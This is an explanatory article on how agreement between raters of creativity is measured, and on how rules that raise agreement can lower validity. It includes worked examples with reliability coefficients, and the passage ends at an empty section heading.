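# Inter-rater reliability in judgements of creativity, and what is lost when agreement is raised

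## How creativity is scored and how agreement between raters is measured

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different people's scores for the same items match, or at least rise and fall together. Creativity research depends on it because no instrument can measure the creativity of a poem or an idea, so most studies use human raters, who disagree. Researchers can reduce the disagreement with training, stricter rules, selected raters or software, but the resulting scores may measure something other than creativity. AI developers run the same risk when they use human judgements to evaluate and train their models.

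Much of the evidence comes from the alternate uses task, which asks for as many unusual uses as possible for a common object, such as a brick. Psychologists use it to measure divergent thinking, the production of many different ideas in answer to an open question. Here are five answers, with the scores that two imaginary raters might give them, from 1 (not at all creative) to 5 (very creative).

| Use for a brick | First rater | Second rater |
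|---|---|---|
| Build a wall | 1 | 1 |
| Prop a door open | 2 | 2 |
| Lift it to keep fit | 2 | 3 |
| Grind it into red pigment | 4 | 5 |
| Give it to snails as a dance floor | 5 | 2 |

Both raters are being sensible. The first scores by surprise and rates the snails highly because nobody expects them. The second also wants the use to work, so rates the pigment higher and gives the snails little credit. The standard definition requires a creative idea to be both novel and useful, but it doesn't specify how much weight each should get. *Evaluating Creativity* (2022) starts from this definition and examines how the weight people give to novelty and usefulness shifts with the idea's context and the rater's personality.

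Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct, the quality the researcher wants to measure, which in this case is creativity. A score can be reliable without being valid. In the alternate uses task, for example, people list uses for a common object such as a brick. Researchers often record fluency, the number of ideas a person gives, and elaboration, the amount of detail in an idea, which they often measure by its length. Two people counting the same ideas will almost never differ, so the count is highly reliable. But a person can get a high count by listing only ordinary uses, such as building walls, houses and garden paths, which show little creativity.

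### Rating each idea from 1 to 5

Some researchers score originality by how rare an answer is in the sample or by looking it up in a fixed list, and software can now do the scoring too. When people do the rating, many studies follow a method that the psychologist Paul Silvia and his colleagues published in 2008. *A snapshot of creativity* (Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum, 2009) describes its use with 226 students. The students were told to be creative and had three minutes to think of uses for a brick and three for a knife. They then circled the two answers that seemed best. Three research assistants each scored all 3,224 answers from 1 to 5. They saw the answers in alphabetical order, so they could not tell who had written an idea, how many others that person had, or whether the writer had circled it.

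The assistants had three criteria for a creative idea: it is uncommon, remote and clever. These criteria go back to work by the psychologist J. P. Guilford and his collaborators in the 1950s. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) describes an uncommon response as a rare one and a remote response as one far from everyday ideas. The 2008 guidelines describe clever ideas as ones that strike people as insightful, ironic, humorous, fitting or smart. The rater combines all three criteria into a single score, which makes it hard to tell how different raters weighed them, as Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018) point out in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*. The snails are remote and uncommon, but raters may disagree about whether they are clever, and the guidelines allow either a 5 or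 a 2.

Hass and colleagues worded their scale differently, from a "very obvious/ordinary use" to a "very imaginative/re-contextualized use". They left out the word "creativity" because people have idiosyncratic ideas of what it is. They also preferred "obvious" to "common", because a common answer, such as making art out of bricks, can still be a different kind of idea from building something. In *What Enables Novel Thoughts?*, two judges gave each use for a brick separate scores for creativity, novelty and usefulness.

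Research teams vary widely in how much they train raters to use the scale. The inventors of the 2008 method gave little training. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to their critics, Silvia, Winterstein and Willse (2008) wrote that they wanted the raters' scores to be largely independent, and guessed that agreement was therefore near the low end of what is possible. Other teams train raters much more. For *Puffed Up Creativity?*, a study of Chinese high-tech companies, three raters and an author scored a fifth of the data together until they reached consensus, and then the raters worked alone. Pellegrino, Saretzki and Benedek (2025), in *Controlling Rater Effects in Divergent Thinking Assessment*, call rater training an essential part of scoring divergent thinking tasks.

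### The consensual assessment technique

Teresa Amabile, a social psychologist, published the consensual assessment technique in 1982 as a way to compare the poems, collages and stories that people make under different conditions. For this technique, she defined a product as creative to the extent that people who know the domain, working independently, agree that it is.

Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, set out the procedure. The judges should have roughly equal experience of the domain. They do not confer, and the researcher gives them no criteria. They rate the products against one another rather than against the best work in the field, because ordinary volunteers' poems would all score near the bottom if compared with published ones. Each judge sees the products in a different random order, because a shared order could produce agreement by itself. When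 researchers use the technique on a new kind of task, the judges also rate technical quality and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal, so that researchers can check whether the judges are rating creativity separately from how well made a product is or how much they like it.

The instructions given to judges can leave creativity undefined. Baer, Kaufman and Gentile (2004), in *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, reprint instructions that Baer had used for children's stories. These tell judges to ignore grammar, organisation and so on as far as they can, and add, "What creativity means to you can remain a mystery".

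Training is forbidden, although in many earlier studies researchers had given judges a definition or taught them beforehand to agree. Hennessey and colleagues object that this casts doubt on what the agreement means. Suppose a researcher teaches ten people that remote ideas deserve high marks, and they then mark accordingly. Their agreement is evidence that the lesson worked, but no longer evidence that ten people who know poetry can each recognise a creative poem. Training also brings the researcher's own notion of creativity into the scores, whereas Amabile wanted only the judges' notions.

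Amabile's method therefore depends heavily on agreement. Hennessey and colleagues hold that inter-rater reliability is by definition equivalent to construct validity here, since a product is highly creative if suitable judges independently agree that it is. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), however, write in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* that high agreement shows only that the ratings are not random. Experts can still share an inappropriate standard or misread the instructions. This seems the safer reading, and Amabile's own precautions support it, since random orders and extra rating scales would be unnecessary if judges could never agree for the wrong reasons.

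The consensual technique relies on expert judges, which is a problem for tasks such as thinking of uses for a brick. Poets can judge poetry, but as Silvia and colleagues remark, it is difficult to say what an expert in divergent thinking would be. In practice, the distinction between the consensual technique and Silvia's method is blurred. *Creativity across the lifespan*, for example, which tested people on a can, a paperclip and a brick, cites both for the same set of scores.

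### Absolute agreement and consistency

Suppose two raters score four answers like this:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Raters A and B put the answers in the same order with the same gaps between them, so their consistency is perfect. But B scores every answer higher than A does, so their exact agreement is zero.

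Whether B's generosity matters depends on how the scores are used. Most psychological studies only compare people with one another, and if both raters score everyone, the extra point cancels out. Hass and colleagues distinguish these relative decisions from absolute ones, such as whether someone passes an entrance examination. A school that admits every child with a 4 would admit one child on A's scores and two on B's. The extra point also distorts comparisons when the raters split the answers between them, because everyone whose answers went to B looks a point more creative.

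Real gaps can be wider than this. Kaufman and colleagues had ten published poets and 106 college students rate about 200 short science-fiction poems on a scale of 1 to 6. The students' mean rating was 4.47 and the poets' was 3.09.

### The coefficients

The **intraclass correlation (ICC)** is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the items. Scores vary for three reasons: some items are better than others, some raters are more generous than others, and there is a remainder, which mixes chance with individual raters' opinions of individual items. For a single rater, the two main versions are:

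ICC for consistency = item variance / (item variance + remainder)

ICC for absolute agreement = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + remainder)

In the table for A and B, the item variance is 1.67, the rater variance is 0.5 and the remainder is zero. Consistency is therefore 1.00, and absolute agreement is 1.67 / 2.17, or .77. Calculating either measure for the average score of k raters means dividing the rater variance and the remainder by k, which raises the result unless it is already perfect.

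An ICC means little unless the reader knows which version it is. In *A scattered CAT*, a critical review of the consensual assessment technique, Cseh and Jeffries (2019) count six versions in the original scheme and ten in a later one, and note that many researchers do not say which they used. In a common notation, ICC(2,k) treats the raters as a sample from a larger pool and measures absolute agreement, while ICC(3,k) measures consistency among these particular raters. The k is the number of raters in the average, and a 1 in its place means a single rater.

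**Cronbach's alpha** is a measure of the consistency of a panel's average rating. Add up the raters' scores for each item to get a total, and then:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the raters' separate variances / variance of the totals)

When the raters' scores rise and fall together, their totals vary more, which shrinks the fraction and raises alpha. A and B each have a variance of 1.67 and their totals have a variance of 6.67, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 3.33 / 6.67), which is exactly 1. Alpha equals the consistency ICC for the average of k raters, so it does not reflect differences in how generous the raters are. The scores of the two raters of the brick answers at the start correlate at only .46, and alpha for their average is .63.

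**Krippendorff's alpha**, despite the name, is a different kind of number. It measures agreement between individual raters, corrected for chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement observed between raters with the disagreement expected by chance. For numerical ratings, disagreement is the average squared difference between pairs of scores. Observed disagreement uses pairs of scores for the same item, and chance disagreement uses pairs from all the scores, regardless of item. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means that raters disagree more than chance would predict. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend Krippendorff's alpha as the standard measure because it works for any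 number of raters, allows missing scores and does not rise merely because the panel is larger. They accept Cronbach's alpha as a measure of how reliable an average is, but not as a measure of agreement.

The next table applies all of these to A and B. The last column does the same with B two points above A on a six-point scale.

| Measure | B one point higher | B two points higher |
|---|---|---|
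| Identical scores | 0% | 0% |
| Cronbach's alpha | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency, one rater | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, one rater | .77 | .45 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, scores as numbers | .71 | .22 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, scores as unordered categories | −.12 | −.08 |

All of these figures are correct, but reporting only Cronbach's alpha would make the raters look perfectly reliable, while reporting only the percentage of identical scores would make them look completely unreliable. The measure in the bottom row treats a 4 and a 5 as being as far apart as a 1 and a 5, so it ignores most of what the raters had in common. Hayes and Krippendorff show the same effect in an example with five observers and 40 newspaper articles. Krippendorff's alpha is .76 when the four rating levels are treated as ordered and .48 when they are treated as unordered categories.

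All of these coefficients also depend on how much the items vary, and good raters can get low values when the items are much alike. If two raters score 20 dull uses for a brick, and each gives one use a 2 and the rest a 1 but they pick different uses for the 2, they match on 90 per cent of the answers. Krippendorff's alpha is still about −.03, because when nearly every score is a 1, chance alone would produce that much matching. More varied items can raise the coefficient. Baer and colleagues had 13 experts rate stories, personal narratives and poems by eighth-grade pupils from across the United States and found Cronbach's alphas from .87 to .96, higher than in almost all earlier work with the technique. They attributed this to the unusually wide range of creativity in the sample. A coefficient therefore describes the raters and the items together, and it can change when the same raters score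 new items.

### Adding raters

One person's quirks matter less in an average of ten. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain. If r is the reliability of a single rater, then for the average of n raters:

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If a single rater's reliability is .30, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of .60 / 1.30, or about .46, by the Spearman-Brown formula. For five raters it is 1.50 / 2.20, or .68, and for ten it is 3.00 / 3.70, or .81. The formula assumes that the added raters are about as good as the original ones. Adding raters makes the average more reliable, but the individual raters' scores still correlate with each other at .30.

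Steadier averages are useful, and a researcher who will use only the average is right to report its reliability. But any panel whose members agree even slightly can pass a fixed cut-off if it is large enough. Hennessey and colleagues treat .70 as acceptable agreement in most cases. A panel needs six judges to reach .70 when single-rater reliability is .30, 18 when it is .12, and 45 when it is .05. Cseh and Jeffries report that Amabile declined to name an ideal number of judges and said that it should depend largely on what acceptable agreement required. Taken literally, that advice lets researchers add judges until they reach .70. Panels in the studies Cseh and Jeffries review range from two judges to well over a hundred, though one handbook they cite suggests five to ten.

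Using the formula in reverse to estimate the reliability of a single rater from that of a panel makes panels of different sizes comparable. Pellegrino and colleagues reanalysed answers to the alternate uses task that three raters had scored. In *Creativity across the lifespan*, three raters scored uses for a brick, and in *Use or Consequences*, two lay raters recruited online did the same. The poets and students are from the study by Kaufman and colleagues.

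| Panel | Items | Reliability of the average | Implied for one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 students (Kaufman and colleagues) | Poems | .935 | .12 |
| 3 raters (Pellegrino and colleagues) | Uses for a paperclip | .84 | .64 |
| 10 poets (Kaufman and colleagues) | Poems | .832 | .33 |
| 3 raters (*Creativity across the lifespan*) | Uses for a brick | .75 | .50 |
| 2 lay raters (*Use or Consequences*) | Uses for a brick | .50 | .33 |

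The panel with the highest reliability figure has the weakest agreement between individual raters. The two lay raters fall well below the .70 cut-off, although the implied agreement between them is almost three times that between two students. The table cannot be used to rank the raters, because the tasks differ and the lay raters' figure is for absolute agreement. Kaufman and colleagues saw the problem of panel size in their own data and adjusted the figures for students and poets to panels of ten. The students' figure fell from .935 to .575, while the poets' stayed above .80.

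Even so, the average ratings of the 106 students were very stable, so a second group of the same size from the same university would probably have ranked the poems in much the same way. Yet the students' averages correlated only .216 with the poets' averages. Kaufman and colleagues concluded that the students did share a standard, but a different one from the poets'.

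## Measurement theory: when more agreement makes a worse measure

The students and the poets who rated the science-fiction poems each produced steady averages, but the two sets of averages had little in common. Classical test theory, the standard mathematics of mental tests, shows how that can happen. It treats every score as a true score plus error. For ratings, the true score is the average an answer would get from endlessly many similar raters, and reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true scores. The word "true" is misleading because the true score depends on the kind of rater and may have little to do with creativity.

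### The ceiling on validity

Take validity to be the correlation between the scores and the actual creativity of the ideas. Nobody can calculate it directly, because nobody has a list of the actual creativity of ideas, but the theory still limits how high it can be:

validity = √reliability × correlation between true scores and creativity

Classical test theory assumes that error is unrelated to creativity. Error therefore only adds spread to the scores, which lowers their validity, meaning their correlation with creativity, to √reliability times what it would be without error. Since no correlation can exceed 1, validity cannot exceed √reliability. Scores with a reliability of .81 can have a validity of at most .90, and scores with a reliability of .25 can reach only .50, so researchers have good reason to worry when raters barely agree.

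But high reliability doesn't guarantee any validity. The square root of a measure's reliability is the upper limit on its validity. For a simple count of ideas, that limit is close to 1, yet the count could be unrelated to creativity.

In the formula above, reliability equals the square of validity only when true scores and creativity correlate perfectly. Linacre (1996) notes in *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?* that one might expect this equality. A researcher who reports only agreement in effect assumes that perfect correlation. Reporting only agreement seems to be common. Haiying Long and Jue Wang reviewed 84 studies using subjective ratings of creativity, and most concentrated on the judges' consistency, according to the University of Kansas (2022) in *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid*. The studies rarely revealed whether judges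 scored a work highly because it was creative or because they liked it.

### A model of a rating

A simple model shows what can go wrong. Suppose that each rating is a sum of four parts:

rating = a × creativity + b × irrelevant trait + personal standard + noise

The irrelevant trait is something all the raters notice that moves all their scores in the same direction, such as the length of an answer. The numbers a and b are the weights raters give to creativity and this trait. A personal standard is one rater's stable way of judging, such as a fondness for jokes. Noise is whatever would change if the same rater scored the same answer again.

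Irrelevant traits can be hard to spot. Hennessey and colleagues mention a study in which two supervisors independently rated the same employees' creativity, and their ratings correlated highly. But both supervisors knew the employees, so the same bias could have affected their ratings.

To keep the algebra short, let creativity and the irrelevant trait be uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and let the raters' personal standards and noise be independent of these and of one another. Call the combined variance of personal standard and noise the remainder. For the average of five raters:

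variance of the average = a² + b² + remainder / 5

All five raters respond to creativity and to the irrelevant trait in the same way, so averaging shrinks only the remainder. It follows that:

reliability = (a² + b²) / (a² + b² + remainder / 5)

validity = a / √(a² + b² + remainder / 5)

The irrelevant trait appears in both the top and bottom of the reliability fraction, but only in the bottom of the validity fraction. If raters give it more weight and nothing else changes, reliability rises and validity falls. This is the effect of irrelevant shared variance, meaning score differences that raters agree on but that come from something other than creativity.

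Uses for a brick could be scored under either of two rules. Under the loose rule, raters judge how creative each use is. If a² = 1, b² = 0.2 and the remainder is 1.8, the variance of the five-rater average is 1 + 0.2 + 1.8/5 = 1.56. Reliability is then 1.2 / 1.56, or .77, and validity is 1 / √1.56, or .80.

Under the strict rule, raters add a point for every specific detail in the answer. Raters can count details, so personal standards and noise have less influence, and the remainder falls to 0.5. But the scores now depend more on detail than on creativity, with a² = 0.5 and b² = 1.5. The variance of the average is 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.1 = 2.10. Reliability is 2.0 / 2.10, or .95, and validity is √0.5 / √2.10, or .49. Creativity accounts for 24 per cent of the variance in the average score, down from 64 per cent under the loose rule.

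A researcher who looked only at the reliabilities would choose the strict rule, because the raters agree more when they use it. The ratings alone would not show that this was a mistake, so the researcher would need evidence from outside the panel to discover it.

Adding raters is a safer way to raise reliability. Thirty raters under the loose rule would match the strict panel's reliability of .95, with a validity of .89. Under the strict rule, extra raters would barely raise validity, which would reach only .50 even with an infinite panel, because every rater shares the rule's main fault.

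In *Divergent Thinking Tests Have Problems, But This Is Not the Solution* (Baer, 2008), the psychologist John Baer criticises the scoring method that Silvia and his colleagues proposed in 2008. He shares Hennessey and colleagues' objection to training, and adds that any validity in the scores would have to come from the rubric, and so from the judgement of the psychologist who wrote it. The model supports this, but it also shows that a rubric can raise a as well as agreement if the psychologist knows what makes an idea creative and writes it down well.

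### When agreement and validity rise together

A rule can also improve both figures. Suppose some raters give high marks to violent uses for a brick because they find them funny, while others give them low marks out of disgust. These reactions move the marks in opposite directions, so they belong to the remainder. The researcher then tells all the raters to ignore whether they approve of a use, which halves the remainder.

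Or suppose all the raters favour long answers. The researcher cuts every answer to about the same length before the raters see it, which removes the irrelevant trait. The table gives the results for five raters, starting from the two rules above.

| Rule | a² | b² | Remainder | Reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose rule | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | .77 | .80 |
| Strict rule, a point for each detail | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | .95 | .49 |
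| Loose rule, ignore whether you approve | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | .87 | .85 |
| Loose rule, answers of equal length | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | .74 | .86 |
| Loose rule with both changes | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | .85 | .92 |

Equalising the answers' length improves validity but lowers reliability, because differences in length were one of the things the raters agreed about. A researcher who looked only at the agreement coefficient would undo the improvement. With both changes, reliability and validity are higher than under the original loose rule.

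So there is no general trade-off between agreement and validity. Rearranging the two formulas gives the condition:

validity² = reliability × a² / (a² + b²)

The last term is creativity's share of what the raters agree on, which is 83 per cent under the loose rule. A new rule that raised reliability from .77 to .95 would increase validity only if this share stayed above 67 per cent. The strict rule reduces it to 25 per cent, so validity falls.

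Assuming that creativity and the irrelevant trait are uncorrelated makes the strict rule look worse than it often would in practice. People with creative ideas may also describe them in more detail. If creativity and detail correlate at .50, the strict rule's validity is .77, against .86 for the loose one. But if everyone learns that detail earns points, people with dull ideas can add detail too, so the correlation will weaken and the strict rule's validity will fall back towards .49.

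### The attenuation paradox

Validity can also fall as reliability rises even when a test contains nothing irrelevant. The psychologist Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces it to work by Harold Gulliksen and Ledyard Tucker in the 1940s.

Tucker considered a test made of equally difficult questions, each marked right or wrong. If the questions are perfectly reliable, they are also perfectly correlated, so anyone who gets one right gets them all right, and the only possible scores are zero and full marks. A test of forty such questions gives no more information than a single question. If ability follows a bell curve and the questions divide people at the midpoint, the correlation between score and ability is √(2/π), or about .80, rather than 1. Slightly less reliable questions would give people a range of scores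 and could measure ability better.

Linacre simulated a version of this with 40 right-or-wrong questions and 1,000 samples of 114 people, varying the spread of ability within each sample. As the spread grew, the reliability of the total scores kept rising. Validity also rose at first, then levelled off and fell, because the test compressed a wider range of abilities into the same narrow range of scores.

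The same thing could happen to a panel rating creativity. Suppose raters must give a 1 to any use for a brick on a list of common uses, and a 5 to any other use. They will agree perfectly, but grinding the brick into pigment and giving it to snails as a dance floor will both get a 5, so the scores will not distinguish them. A little disagreement can preserve such differences. If one idea deserves 2.6 and another 3.4, raters who all round in the same way will give both a 3. Less consistent raters will give the first idea a few 2s and the second a few 4s, so the averages will differ.

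On a five-point scale, however, the loss is small. If creativity follows a bell curve centred on the middle score, and the cut-offs between scores are one standard deviation apart, scores from raters who agree perfectly still have a validity of about .95.

This fits the psychometrician Frederic Lord's reply to Loevinger. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* (Lord, 1954), he argued that the usual correlation coefficient was inadequate for the problem and should be replaced by one for curved relationships. With the better coefficient, the paradox still occurs, but over a smaller range. He added that people often greatly exaggerate how much the paradox affects real achievement and aptitude tests. He also objected to summing up a test in one validity figure for a whole group, because a test's value depends on how well it discriminates for a particular decision about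 a particular person. Tucker's extreme test would work well for picking out the top half of a class but would be useless for picking out the top tenth.

Other psychometricians were no more alarmed. In *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Engelhard reports that Gulliksen ignored the problem in his 1950 textbook, and that Tucker worked out the mathematics but still thought it safer for reliabilities to be too high than too low.

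The attenuation paradox cannot occur in the model of ratings above. When b is zero, any cut in the remainder raises both reliability and validity, because the model lets a rating take any value instead of limiting it to a fixed set of steps. The paradox makes a panel give the same score to ideas that deserve different ones, whereas the strict rule makes raters put a dull, detailed idea above a brilliant short one. A finer scale would help with the first problem but would not correct the order in the second.

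### Disagreement as error around a true score

The calculations so far count everything that raters do not share as error, an assumption common well beyond creativity research. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the convention in content analysis, where coders sort texts into categories. Researchers in that field assume that each text has one correct classification, and they attribute disagreement either to coder bias, meaning an individual's own way of applying the rules, or to random mistakes.

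The assumption works well for random mistakes. If a tired rater types 2 instead of 4, the mistake contains no information about the idea, and averaging reduces its effect. But to find out how much of the remainder comes from random mistakes, researchers have to ask the same people to rate the same answers again.

Under the loose rule, a single rater's scores have a variance of 3.0, made up of 1.2 that all raters share and 1.8 that they do not. Two raters' scores will therefore correlate at 1.2 / 3.0, or .40. If the 1.8 is all noise, one rater's first and second scores will also correlate at .40. If 1.2 of it is personal standard and only 0.6 is noise, raters will disagree with one another but each will be consistent, and a rater's first and second scores will correlate at 2.4 / 3.0, or .80, provided that the rater does not remember the first scores.

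Whether the raters' disagreement is error depends on what creativity is. Suppose an idea's creativity is the sum of its novelty and its usefulness, which are uncorrelated and vary equally. One rater scores only novelty and the other only usefulness. Their scores are uncorrelated, so Cronbach's alpha is zero and the ceiling formula appears to allow no validity, but their average score correlates perfectly with creativity.

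The ceiling is still mathematically sound, but it applies only if error is unrelated to creativity. Here, alpha counts as error two things that together make up creativity. Suppose a researcher trains the pair to agree, and both learn to score only novelty. Alpha rises from 0 to 1, but validity falls from 1 to .71 because the training has removed half of what the researcher wanted to measure, without adding any irrelevant trait.

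Real raters are unlikely to divide the work so neatly, and a researcher cannot assume that a panel with low agreement is excellent. But the example shows why the error view needs evidence. That view fits best when raters could check the answer, such as how many uses a person listed.

### Expert consensus as the definition of creativity

Amabile's consensual assessment technique defines creativity as what suitable judges agree is creative, which avoids the idea of a hidden correct score. Baer defends the technique by comparing it to the Nobel Prize, which experts in a field award without a psychologist's rubric. He holds that if psychologists disagree with the experts about which work is most creative, the psychologists are wrong.

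One objection is that defining creativity as whatever the judges agree on is circular. Their agreement cannot be evidence that they have recognised creativity, because under this definition they could not have failed to. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute. By that definition, a panel could agree completely and still be measuring something other than creativity.

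Amabile's method partly addresses this problem. Researchers choose judges for their familiarity with the domain, before anyone knows whether they agree. Amabile also separately defined creativity in conceptual terms, as a novel and appropriate response to an open-ended task. Judges rate technical quality and aesthetic appeal as well, which could reveal that they were not rating creativity separately from those qualities. In Amabile's studies of paper collages, ratings of creativity usually correlated closely with ratings of novelty, while most ratings of technical quality had no significant correlation with creativity.

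This answer works, but it gives up part of the original claim by requiring such a check. The check also covers only the irrelevant traits a researcher has thought to measure.

Comparing panels is a harder test. If two panels measure the same thing, the correlation between their averages should be close to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For the students and the poets, this is √(.935 × .832), or .88, but the actual correlation was .216. Dividing .216 by .88 gives an estimated correlation of only .24 between the two groups' true scores.

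Defenders of the consensual technique can reply that the students were the wrong judges. Baer makes this reply by analogy, suggesting that voters for the Directors' Guild Awards and voters for the People's Choice Awards might each agree well among themselves and still choose different films.

But groups with some relevant knowledge can also differ. Cseh and Jeffries describe a 1982 study in which Amabile had psychologists, art teachers and artists rate children's collages. Agreement was lowest among the psychologists, at .73, and highest among the art teachers, at .88. Two panels this reliable should correlate at .73 or more if they measure the same thing. Baer cites correlations of .44 and .65 from a comparison of the same three kinds of judge. These lower figures suggest that the groups' standards differ somewhat, though correlations from a small set of products can be quite inaccurate.

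Researchers therefore have to decide whose consensus counts, and they cannot settle this by measuring how well raters agree. It is hard to say who the experts are on uses for a brick, and Baer tentatively suggests psychologists who study divergent thinking, or perhaps even novices, as judges. Until researchers settle that question, they cannot use the consensual definition to determine which panel's scores for the brick answers are valid.

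### Valid disagreement

Baden and colleagues argue that coders sometimes disagree because a text supports more than one reading, which they call valid disagreement. If researchers respond by tightening the rules until everyone gives the same answer, they are "buying reliability at the cost of validity", because the data no longer show that the text can be read in more than one way.

They distinguish three ways it arises. A text may be ambiguous because it gives too little information. During the 2020 American election, a columnist tweeted, "Trump's going to get re-elected, isn't he?", and coders could not be sure whether this was a prediction. A text may also carry several meanings. The slogan "It's the economy, stupid" is about both economics and politics. Finally, the coding scheme may offer two correct ways to record one meaning. If a politician writes that a candidate "will likely not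 win", one coder can record a likely defeat and another an unlikely victory.

Rules can settle each of these cases, but they can also make the measure worse. Telling coders to record only what a text states openly leaves out people who hint or hedge. In a study of conspiracy theories in readers' comments, most of the relevant comments were ambiguous, so such a rule would have discarded them. If coders are told to read as a particular kind of person, their codes reflect how that kind of person might interpret the text. A tie-breaking rule for likely defeats and unlikely victories can lead coders to record the same prediction differently depending on its wording.

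The first two kinds carry over easily to creativity. The one-word answer "art" might mean a painted brick or a sculpture carved from brick dust, and the rater has to guess. The dance floor for snails is both a joke and a proposal. A rater who enjoys the joke and one who doubts that snails would use the dance floor may both have understood the answer.

Averaging puts ideas that divide raters at a disadvantage. In the example at the start, the snails average 3.5 and the pigment 4.5, although one rater gave the snails the top score. On a scale that stops at 5, an idea can reach the top only if nearly everyone likes it.

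*Is Curiosity Killed by the CAT?* looks for this effect in real ratings by reanalysing the scores given to creatures that 872 American eighth-graders invented, drew and described. Two teams of three teaching artists had each scored about half the creatures, and their combined scores were highly reliable, with ICCs of .91 and .90. The reanalysis selects small groups of creatures by their average score and how much the raters differed. The creatures that everyone rated highly tended to be complete, detailed and refined. Raters were more likely to disagree over humour and surprise. One student's creature was a book called Smile, which two raters gave a 4 and the third gave a 1. Another student left the picture blank and explained that the creature was an invisible ghost.

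These cases make valid disagreement plausible but do not establish it. Among 872 creatures, chance would produce some wide splits, and the reanalysis selected the widest. Often only one of the three raters disagreed with the other two. The researchers also inferred the explanations from the drawings rather than asking the raters why they disagreed. The finding about completeness may be more important. If raters agree more about finished, detailed work whether or not it is creative, completeness could be the irrelevant trait in the model, even though these raters were using their own idea of creativity.

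### What would tell the three views apart

Baden and colleagues propose a test to distinguish valid disagreement from coder bias. If a text really has two meanings, a new group of coders should split over it too. If the disagreement comes from one coder's habits, that coder should differ from the others on many different texts. To apply this test to creativity ratings, a researcher needs several people to rate each idea, a second panel to rate the same ideas, and some of the raters to score them twice.

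| What the researcher finds | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A rater's departures from the panel do not recur when the rater scores the ideas again | Random error |
| The same rater departs from the panel in the same way on many ideas, and again on a second occasion | Personal standards |
| A second, independent panel splits over the same ideas as the first | Valid disagreement |
| Separate panels of experts give similar averages, and these differ from their ratings of technical quality and liking | Expert consensus |

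A researcher could find all of these in the same data, since some disagreements may be slips and others real differences of opinion. Personal standards are the hardest result to interpret. Someone who holds the error view would call them bias, but in the example of the novelty rater and the usefulness rater, they made the average valid.

The test for valid disagreement needs two precautions. First, raters have more room to differ on ideas in the middle of a scale than on ideas at either end, so two panels could split over the same ideas just because those ideas score near the middle. The researcher should therefore compare ideas with similar average scores. Second, a badly worded answer will divide every panel, and the split may reflect the wording more than the raters' views of creativity. The researcher can check this by rewording the answer clearly and giving it to new raters. The wording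 was the problem if they now agree, but if they understand the dance floor for snails and still split between 5 and 2, they disagree about what makes an idea creative.

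## Analyses of rating panels: where disagreement comes from

Researchers usually ask each rater to score each idea once and then report a single coefficient for the whole panel. A closer analysis of the same scores can show whether some raters simply gave higher marks than others, whether the panel split over a few odd ideas, and sometimes whether the raters cared about different qualities.

### Splitting the variance

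Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variance of a set of ratings among its possible sources. When every rater scores every item once, the sources are the same three as in the ICC: the items, the raters, and a remainder. The remainder mixes error with item-by-rater variance, which comes from individual raters' opinions of particular ideas.

The two imaginary raters of the brick answers gave average scores of 2.8 and 2.6, so they were about equally generous, and the estimated rater variance is zero. The item variance is 1.15 and the remaining variance is 1.35. Nearly three quarters of that remaining variance comes from the snail answer, which got a 5 from one rater and a 2 from the other. Telling the second rater to be more generous would therefore achieve very little. Asking both raters how they interpreted the snail answer would be more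 useful.

The theory goes further than the ICC when people do several tasks, because then tasks are a source of variance too. Primi, Silvia and colleagues (2019), in *Applying many-facet Rasch modeling in the assessment of creativity*, note that researchers typically report either how consistent the tasks were or how well the raters agreed, and leave out the other. Suppose that people's creativity has a variance of 1.0. Another 0.8 arises because people do better on some tasks than on others, 0.2 because raters take to some people's answers more than others, and 1.0 is left over. Then:

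reliability = 1 / (1 + 0.8 / tasks + 0.2 / raters + 1 / (tasks × raters))

With two tasks and three raters, reliability is .61. A researcher who knew only that the raters disagreed would probably add more raters, but doubling their number raises reliability only to .66. Doubling the tasks instead raises it to .74 with the same number of ratings.

Long and Pang (2015), in *Rater effects in creativity assessment*, applied the theory to 2,160 ratings by 45 people in three groups. They also asked the raters to explain their scores and held 12 long interviews. According to *What Makes Children’s Responses to Creativity Assessments Difficult to Judge Reliably?* (Dumas, Acar and colleagues, 2023), Long and Pang's three groups were educational researchers, sixth-grade teachers, and undergraduates with no experience of the age group, and all of them rated sixth-graders' answers.

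Dependability, the version of reliability that counts differences in raters' generosity as error, was low in all three groups. Judging from the explanations and interviews, raters disagreed because they went about the task differently, used the scale differently and held different beliefs about creativity. According to Dumas and colleagues, the raters compared each answer with their own idea of a normal answer, which depended on what they already knew. The teachers gave the highest marks and the researchers the lowest, although agreement within each group was about the same.

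These causes need different remedies. A statistician can correct afterwards for a rater who never gives a 5, but if two raters believe different things about creativity, adjusting their averages won't make them agree on which ideas are best.

### Severe and generous raters

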